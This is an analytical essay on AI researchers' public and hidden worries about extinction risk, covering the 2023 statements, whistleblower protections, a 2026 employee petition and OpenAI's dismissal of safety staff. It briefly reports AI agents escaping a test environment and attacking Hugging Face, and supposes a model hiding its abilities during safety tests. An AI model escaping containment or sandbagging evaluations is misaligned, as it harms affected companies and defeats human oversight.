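In the preamble to the joint statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this. Most of the statement's design served that purpose.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organisers kept the text to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about the details. He thought a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. A short text is also easier to defend, because a signatory whose colleagues scoff does not have to justify a six-month pause or a prediction of a particular disaster. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war probably helped too, since respectable people had worried about both for decades.

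The organisers showed the sentence first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. By then Hinton had left Google and given his interviews, so he risked little by signing. The sentence then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. Anyone approached at that stage who learned of Hinton's signature would have known they would not be signing alone.

The Center for AI Safety checked every name, and the pause letter had shown why this mattered. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people maliciously added false names. It also acknowledges that some genuine signatories had hedged. A list creates common knowledge only if readers believe it, and a reader who has seen one name withdrawn has reason to doubt the rest.

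But verifying signatures took time. Another LessWrong commenter complained that new signatures were not appearing, and said that most academics would gain more from learning who at their own university had signed than from seeing Hinton's name. A helper replied that a team was publishing names as fast as it could check them. The complaint was a good one, because a junior researcher can know that Hinton is worried without knowing whether anyone in her department is.

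The organisers released the names together on 30 May. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that they had timed the release to coincide with a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were expected to discuss regulating AI.

By signing the statement, the company heads showed their staff that signing was acceptable. A Google DeepMind engineer had little reason to expect trouble for agreeing with Hassabis. Three DeepMind research scientists had signed the pause letter without his approval, though one of them had co-founded the institute that published it. But far more of the company's staff signed the statement, which Hassabis had signed too.

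The company heads may also have needed others to sign with them. If Altman alone had said that advanced AI might kill everyone, customers could have wondered why OpenAI's products were more dangerous than its rivals'. When three competitors say it on the same day, none of them is put at a disadvantage.

### Ten signatures on one morning

The ten worried researchers with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 stay silent when they have to speak one at a time, but they could all speak at once. An organiser can privately show each of them a one-sentence statement and promise to publish it only if all ten sign. Each would then be speaking with nine others, which is enough for even the most cautious of them.

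More generally, if an organiser releases n names at once, each signatory has n − 1 companions. Everyone on the list is content to be there if

highest threshold on the list ≤ n − 1

For the full group, the highest threshold is 9 and n − 1 is also 9.

The organiser can manage with far fewer signatures. If she publishes only the two researchers whose threshold is 1, each has the one companion she needs. The next researcher then sees two names and speaks, the one after sees three, and so on until all ten have spoken. She needs a longer list for the group with thresholds of 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which stalled after two people because nobody had a threshold of 2. Three names are too few, because someone with a threshold of 3 would have only two companions. Four names, with thresholds of 0, 1, 3 and 3, are enough to get past that gap, and the other six will follow.

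The more cautious researchers have to trust the organiser not to publish a joint statement until enough people have signed. If she publishes it with only five names, someone who agreed to sign only alongside nine others has four co-signatories and may regret signing. Crowdfunding sites solve a similar problem by taking people's money only if enough others pledge. An organiser without such a rule can start with people who will sign regardless of who else does, as Hinton presumably would have, and show their names to the rest.

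If ten worried researchers release a joint statement on a Tuesday, a newspaper that found no worried researchers on Monday will now find ten, even though none of them has become more worried or has a new job or contract. The date reflects only when the organiser was ready. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the signatories of the real statement had "come clean" all at once, though he later added that this might not be true. Some of them may have hidden their worry for years, but the same list could have appeared if they had all become worried that April. Releasing the names together also hides who would have spoken first, which would have been a clue to who needed the least encouragement.

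### Marketing, or a bid for friendly rules?

Many journalists suspected that the company heads had signed for commercial reasons. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had already argued in the Los Angeles Times that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing. A machine that could end the world also sounds capable of transforming a customer's business. HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* adds that when DeepMind's founders first sought money from investors such as Peter Thiel, they talked openly about the risks and got the funding they needed.

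The DeepMind example shows that founders can talk about extinction without frightening investors away, but it fits poorly with the charge of insincerity. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg were giving this warning before they had a product, and Legg had written much the same in his doctoral thesis. Musk is a better example for the sceptics, because he signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched a rival AI company, xAI, that July.

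Critics also accused the companies of wanting regulation that would suit them. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz compared the warnings to the way Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then gained a say in writing the laws. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the reporter Natasha Lomas, who observed that the statement pressed policymakers to focus on reducing risks and did not call for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's lead. LeCun became one of the most prominent people to accuse industry leaders of spreading fear to capture regulators.

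The suspicion was reasonable. Altman supported a licence for the makers of the largest models, which an established company could obtain more easily than a new one. He had also threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, which he said went too far, before partly retracting the threat, as DW reported. He may have wanted rules that would burden his competitors more than OpenAI, but he may also have believed that governments should control the most dangerous systems and leave the others alone. We can't tell his motives from the statement, because it was too vague to favour any particular law.

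However, most of the companies with the most AI to sell did not warn of extinction, even though they would have had good reason to if such warnings helped sales. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, although his own chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed. Jeff Bezos, the chairman of Amazon, said in December 2023 that powerful AI tools were more likely to save people than to destroy them. This is decent evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because OpenAI had to persuade investors that it would change the world, while Microsoft and Amazon already had plenty of money.

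Altman became more reassuring as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. He may have dropped a sales pitch he no longer needed, become less worried, or started to hide a worry that had become bad for business. His signature and his later optimism are therefore both poor evidence of his private opinion.

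The commercial argument is much weaker against the academics who signed. Hinton had just left his job at Google. A critic in Undark extended the argument to academics, suggesting that talk of extinction made AI scientists' work seem important and might bring donations to their laboratories. Specialists in AI safety stood to gain from such donations. Hendrycks later became safety adviser to xAI, although TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid a conflict of interest. But most AI professors worked on other things and could expect little money for signing.

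### Did the warnings crowd out present harms?

The same critic feared that governments would respond to the statement with vague papers and workshops, which would cost far less than dealing with lost jobs, inequality and environmental damage. Other critics pointed to biased algorithms and exploited workers. A company head who publicly warns about superintelligence looks responsible without having to change any current products.

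The organisers of both 2023 texts denied that people had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing future risks. In the pause letter, questions about propaganda and job losses came before the one about losing control of civilisation, and the first work cited in its footnotes was the paper on large language models that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote at the time of their dispute with Google. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it was "crucial" to address the harms people were already suffering. A week later, in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, it backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the industry, to make developers legally liable for harm and let people override a system's decisions.

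These replies are good evidence of what the organisers intended, but the critics were worried about the statement's effect. Ministers and newspapers have limited time, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the statement "very carefully". To find out whether present harms lost out, someone would have to compare how much coverage, money and legislation they received before and after May 2023, and allow for the general surge of interest in AI. Present harms may well have received more of all three while their share of the total fell, which would make both sides partly right.

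### Can people overstate their concern?

Andrew Ng, who had joked about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, did not sign the extinction-risk statement. In *Existential Risk?* he compared the new fears with earlier panics over novels, lifts and cars. He thought this wave was more intense than the last and noted that it had "buy-in from prominent scientists". Most people would take the scientists' support as a reason to worry more, but it could also help a panic spread.

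Timur Kuran, whose theory explains why people hide their opinions, also studied how they come to exaggerate them. In 1999 he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which a belief becomes more convincing the more often people express it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Activists or companies may start the process by publicising a danger. As coverage grows, examples come to mind more easily. People also reason that so many others would not be worried without cause. Some who remain doubtful claim to be worried so that they do not seem ignorant or callous.

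One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases was the scare over Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. They thought the public was far more frightened than the danger justified. But a similar process can draw attention to a real danger that people have neglected, so calling a scare an availability cascade does not show that the fear is unfounded. It is especially hard to tell whether a fear of extinction is justified, because researchers can count poisonings, but nobody has an example of human extinction to remember, and people may draw on films instead.

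The second and third steps, copying others' judgement and seeking their approval, affect people's beliefs differently. Someone persuaded by Hinton's signature reports her new belief honestly, but readers may count it as independent evidence. If 300 people sign mainly because they trust the first 50, the list contains closer to 50 independent judgements than 350. Someone who signs for approval does not believe the statement, so she misrepresents her belief by appearing more alarmed than she is.

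Kuran's model of dissent allows for people signing a warning they don't believe, because speaking can improve a person's reputation once enough others have spoken. A researcher who thinks the danger is nonsense might suffer 2 units of discomfort from signing and gain 0.3 units of approval for each colleague already on the list. She would refuse with six colleagues on the list, when the approval comes to 1.8 units, but sign with seven, when it comes to 2.1. Her threshold is 7, the same as that of one of the ten worried researchers, and nobody who reads the list can tell them apart.

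A LessWrong commenter hoped for roughly this kind of pressure from a conference where famous researchers would discuss the risk openly. Someone inclined to dismiss the risk might then think, "Maybe you should take care when talking about X?" and even wonder whether it was real. The commenter wanted to help worried people speak, but such a conference could also lead sceptics to keep quiet.

In May 2023, the pressure on eminent researchers to sign was evidently weak. Ng and LeCun did not sign, publicly attacked the warnings and kept their standing. Many thousands of other AI researchers never signed either. A doctoral student whose supervisor had signed was in a different position. The published list of AI scientists includes no students, so we can't tell from it how they responded.

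Confidential answers from the signatories would best test whether they had hidden or overstated their worry. If they had hidden it, their answers before the wave should show more worry than their public remarks did. If they overstated it, their answers afterwards should show less worry than the text they signed. Because the extinction-risk statement gave no probability, the clearest sign of overstatement would be a signatory who privately thought that extinction was impossible or not worth any effort to prevent. Schneier comes close, but he misunderstood the sentence and publicly corrected himself within days, which is not how someone afraid of disapproval behaves.

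People who distrust a promise of confidentiality might still answer a list experiment. A pollster randomly divides them into two groups and gives one group four harmless statements and the other the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI poses a serious risk of human extinction". She asks each person only how many of the statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.0 on average and the second with 2.4, about 40 per cent of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, though she can't tell which people they are. If she openly asks a similar group and 60 per cent agree, some of them are probably exaggerating, while if only 20 per cent agree, some are probably hiding their concern. The method needs large groups because in small ones, a few people's answers to the harmless statements can easily obscure the difference.

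What signatories do after the warnings go out of fashion could also help show why they signed. Those who signed for approval would probably fall silent or change sides, while those who were worried would be more likely to keep warning. But some worried people would also fall silent, for the same reasons that kept researchers quiet before 2023, so silence alone would not show that someone had exaggerated.

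## Can people who still work at AI companies speak out?

A Google DeepMind engineer who signed the extinction-risk statement was protected by agreeing with the head of her company, but an employee who thinks her own company is being careless has no such protection. On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for more dependable protection in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have to tell governments little of it and the public nothing, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

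### The right to warn

The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
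3. They would let staff raise concerns with all of these and with the public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already dropped most of what the first principle forbids. The fourth was the most contentious because it would allow staff to share confidential information, which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considered the one firm limit on speaking out. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. But they didn't explain who would decide whether that process had failed, and an employee who has lost an argument may sincerely believe it did.

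Five of the letter's 13 signatories still worked at an AI company. Four of them were at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name, as did six of the eight who had left their companies. The letter said that some signatories feared retaliation. Anonymity protected the four OpenAI employees, but it made their signatures less useful to colleagues, who learned that four people there were worried but not who they were.

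The letter also argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers of AI were not illegal. Suppose a researcher had found in June 2024 that a model concealed its abilities during safety tests, and her company had released it anyway. No American law forbade the release, so she would have had no offence to report.

Employees can find it hard to tell in advance that their company may be breaking the law. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.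 An engineer who had warned about the test environment in June might therefore have been reporting something illegal, but she would have needed expert legal advice to know that.

### What the law protects

By late 2026, lawmakers had partly addressed the letter's argument. The main laws and proposals differ in whom they cover and what those people may report.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
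|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the largest models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | Court orders and legal fees; once the employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the employer must prove it would have acted anyway |
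| New York Labor Law, section 740, in its present form since 2022 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Compensation; the employer must prove that it had another reason for the punishment |
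| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 lets some employees report a danger even if it breaks no law. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest companies must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

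California's legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. Earlier drafts covered contractors and did not limit protection to employees who work on safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these late amendments for weakening the law. Safety researchers are probably the most likely to notice a catastrophic danger, so the law may still cover many of those who need it most. But it might not protect an engineer who runs the company's computers and discovers that a model has escaped its test environment. If not, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

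New York's older law covers more people than SB 53 and doesn't require the danger to be as serious. The letter's complaint about ordinary whistleblower laws doesn't apply to it, but it is of limited use to most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. New York has also passed an AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) explains that the act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents quickly. These duties will also give employees more to report, because a company that hides an incident will be breaking the law.

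In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's website, anonymously if they wished. An anonymous report is safer than a signed one, but it doesn't always hide who made it. If only six people knew about a failed test, their manager may be able to work out which of them reported it.

The EU directive is the only one of the four that can protect someone who goes public. To qualify, they must usually have first reported the matter to the authorities without result, or have good reason to think the danger is imminent. They must also be reporting a breach of EU law, so a dangerous practice that complies with the AI Act is not enough.

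The federal bill would protect staff throughout the United States and stop companies from using employment contracts to waive its protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues called for stronger protection in 2026, and the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) described Congress as inactive on AI that October. If this Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing it, the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it again.

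None of the American measures is designed for employees who post their fears on social media or talk to a journalist. In most of the United States, employers can fire staff for any reason the law does not forbid, so employees who want to warn the public still depend largely on their employer's tolerance.

### Pacing the Frontier

AI companies tolerated a lot of public speech from their employees in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 employees published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters.

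The petition warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It points out that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and it does not mention extinction.

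thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of the launch, using the petition's website for the signatures and LinkedIn for the number of staff.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

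The number of OpenAI signatories later reached 394. No serving OpenAI employee had signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter by name, whereas Trask could now count hundreds from a public web page. One well-known OpenAI employee was listed under his online pseudonym, roon, but he said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

More than nine in ten employees at each company did not sign, but this is weak evidence of what they thought. The figures include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior researchers. Anthropic's share may have been higher because its staff were more worried, because they found it easier to sign, or because more of them heard about the petition.

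Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could safely sign the petition without disagreeing with their employers, because both companies officially endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had also spoken of the "need" to slow down. Achiam, who had objected to the right-to-warn letter, signed the petition.

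Meta's employees are a better test of whether staff can speak out, because those who signed the petition were visibly at odds with their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day the petition appeared, he told the New York Times that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A substantial number of his staff signed anyway, though they had some cover because Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Its staff may have been frightened or unconvinced, or the organisers may not have reached them.

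Some employees went further in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. These remarks are better evidence of candour than the signatures, because the employees chose their own words and said more than OpenAI had endorsed.

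Yet the OpenAI employees whom thezvi quotes mostly blame competition between companies and countries. None of them accuses OpenAI of carelessness, although the public had only just learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the petition's signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signatories and found that they did not want a pause. Many of them were therefore probably not withholding a stronger demand out of fear.

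By July 2026, employees of leading AI companies could say under their own names that AI might escape human control. The petition is the strongest evidence that they no longer had to resign first, though it does much less to show that they could accuse their employers of wrongdoing.

### Witnesses in New York

The two Anthropic researchers who supported Jacob Coxon after he resigned that September came closer to criticising their employer. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week. Coxon prompted this, but it probably helped that current staff confirmed his account of what people at Anthropic believed, since outsiders could not dismiss them as former employees with a grudge.

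On 5 October, Coxon testified before New York City Council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that human extinction could follow. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Coxon also said AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and staff no longer check it very carefully. These claims are more useful to a legislator than a forecast, because an inspector could check them.

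Two other former researchers testified by video. Daniel Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had taken days to find out about the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. He said that before he left, he sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

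Coxon testified voluntarily, but Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena, a legal order to give evidence. A subpoena can make testifying safer, because a former employer will find it harder to complain that the witness volunteered what he knew. The council could in principle also subpoena a current employee who wanted to talk but did not want to seem disloyal.

The researchers who criticised the companies at the hearing had all left them. The current employees who testified were representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Hubinger had volunteered a figure a month earlier,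 but he was speaking for himself. Lawmakers will learn little about what a company's researchers think by asking its policy staff.

Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin had also invited current employees to come forward, openly or in confidence. She was sponsoring a bill to pay whistleblowers. They would receive part of any fine that resulted from their report, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

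The reward might be too small to matter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the larger penalties it collects. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million for each violation, so a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000 per violation, or 15 per cent of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk in 2024. That might still help someone through a year without a job, but fines would have to be much larger for a reward to compensate a well-paid researcher for her shares.

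### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Four days before the hearing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

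OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a further statement on 9 October, it referred to "a thorough investigation" and "clear policies" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not publish details of the violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

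The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they made public on 8 October, and in separate social media posts. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the company's norms at the time. Each says that OpenAI gave a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
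|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies with the knowledge of executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

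They also deny being the source for an article in The Information, an online business publication, about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time and gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni communicated with people outside the company, and that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. They dispute whether the three broke the rules, and whether any violations were the real reason they were dismissed.

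OpenAI may well have had good grounds. A company whose agents have just escaped and broken into another firm has to be careful about who learns the details of its security. Employers also often avoid publishing evidence against people who might sue them, so OpenAI may have evidence even though it hasn't given details.

The researchers' account has the advantage of being specific. The executive whose email Wang opened, the board members who knew about Balesni's work, and METR could all contradict it. But the three researchers have their reputations to protect, and they may not know everything the investigation found. Their letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". If so, it is hard to see how Korbak could have broken a clear policy. Dated copies of the policies and of his messages to METR would do much to settle the matter.

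*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a post in which Balesni went further than the joint letter. He said he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), adds some suggestive dates. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after that.

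The dates look bad for OpenAI, but they don't show its motive. A thorough investigation would have taken more than two days, so OpenAI probably began it before signing the accord. Koch and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, and Turner had just testified against the industry, so none of the three was neutral. OpenAI may have found a real breach of its rules and also been glad of a reason to act, as may have happened when Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021.

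SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is correct. It probably covered them because they worked on safety, but it protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, and METR belongs to neither group. Korbak would also have to show that he had been reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but he describes himself as just doing his job. Balesni's conversations with executives and board members come closer to what the law protects, if he used them to raise a catastrophic danger. The right-to-warn letter had asked companies to let staff take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", which describes METR well.

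### Are their colleagues afraid?

The dismissals could frighten other staff whether or not they were justified, because people respond to what they think might happen to them. Suppose a safety researcher would lose $3 million in unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that a year of frank conversations with outside evaluators will get her fired, her expected loss is $15,000. If the dismissals persuade her that the chance is 1 in 20, her expected loss rises to $150,000. She may then stop talking to METR, even if Korbak did something she would never do.

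OpenAI could reassure her by explaining what the three did wrong, so that she could avoid doing the same and carry on with the rest of her work. Without that explanation, she has to avoid anything that might resemble it. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would be sensible even if all three deserved to lose their jobs.

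There is little direct evidence that colleagues are afraid. The three researchers say in their letter that they are, and Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be dismissed next. The researchers probably still had friends at the company, but they no longer worked there, and it helped their case to say that the dismissals had done wider damage. Forlini found signs of continued controversy among OpenAI's staff. If staff are still arguing about the dismissals, they are not completely silent, though they may be much more careful about what they say to METR.

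The public would have trouble noticing if employees were speaking less frankly. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. If fewer employees talk frankly to outside evaluators, the most likely result is a less informative report whose readers will not know what is missing.

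Someone could still look for the effect by counting how often named safety staff at OpenAI discussed risks in public in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after, and making the same count at Anthropic. If both counts fell, the cause was probably something that affected the whole industry, such as fading interest after the summer. If only OpenAI's fell, the dismissals would be the obvious explanation. METR could run a more sensitive test by confidentially asking the OpenAI employees it deals with whether they now withhold things they would have told it in August.

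## Were researchers already worried in anonymous surveys before 2023?

Researchers who would never tell a journalist that AI might kill everyone can say so on a confidential questionnaire at almost no risk, because their employers and colleagues won't see their answers. If many AI researchers were hiding their worry before 2023, anonymous surveys from those years should have shown it. Two teams asked researchers about AI catastrophes between May and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November and before the pause letter of March 2023.

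Some respondents may not trust that a survey is anonymous, and anonymity makes no difference for people who, like Yoshua Bengio, had avoided thinking about the danger. The published results also describe a whole field, so they can't show what any particular signatory of the 2023 statements thought a year earlier.

### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers three times. Müller and Bostrom (2016) had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Slate Star Codex complained that this survey drew too heavily on people at "weird futurist conferences". AI Impacts and its collaborators instead wrote to people who had recently published at the field's main conferences. Their consent form, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016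 ESPAI questions printout*, promised confidentiality.

The organisers told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. They defined this as machines that could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

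The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| | 2016 | June to August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the organisers asked | Authors at two leading conferences | Authors at the same two conferences | Authors at five conferences and in one journal |
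| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who gave it 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which human-level machines had an even chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The median is the middle answer when responses are ranked from lowest to highest, so a median of 5 per cent means that at least half the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or higher. It does not mean that 5 per cent of researchers expected disaster, which would be much less alarming. Answers also varied widely, and in 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero.

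"Extremely bad" could cover outcomes milder than extinction, so in 2022 the organisers also asked some respondents directly about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was again 5 per cent. Most people who gave a high number on the main question probably had something close to extinction in mind.

### What stayed the same and what moved

Researchers' answers were no gloomier in October 2023 than in summer 2022, before the language models of late 2022 and early 2023 came out. The median stayed the same, the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and fewer people gave 10 per cent or more. If those models had made a previously unconcerned field afraid, the answers should have become much gloomier.

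That last fall is too large to be chance variation in who replied, given 559 answers to the question in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. But people like round numbers, and a change of mood could move someone's answer from 10 to 5, and so across the line. On the direct question about extinction, the average hardly changed, from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a real rise of three or four points could have gone unnoticed, though a doubling could not.

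The 2023 survey also covered more conferences than before, which might have brought in less worried researchers. Grace and colleagues checked this and found that respondents from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the other respondents.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 did not think human-level machines were more dangerous than before, but they expected them much sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which respondents gave such machines an even chance of existing moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

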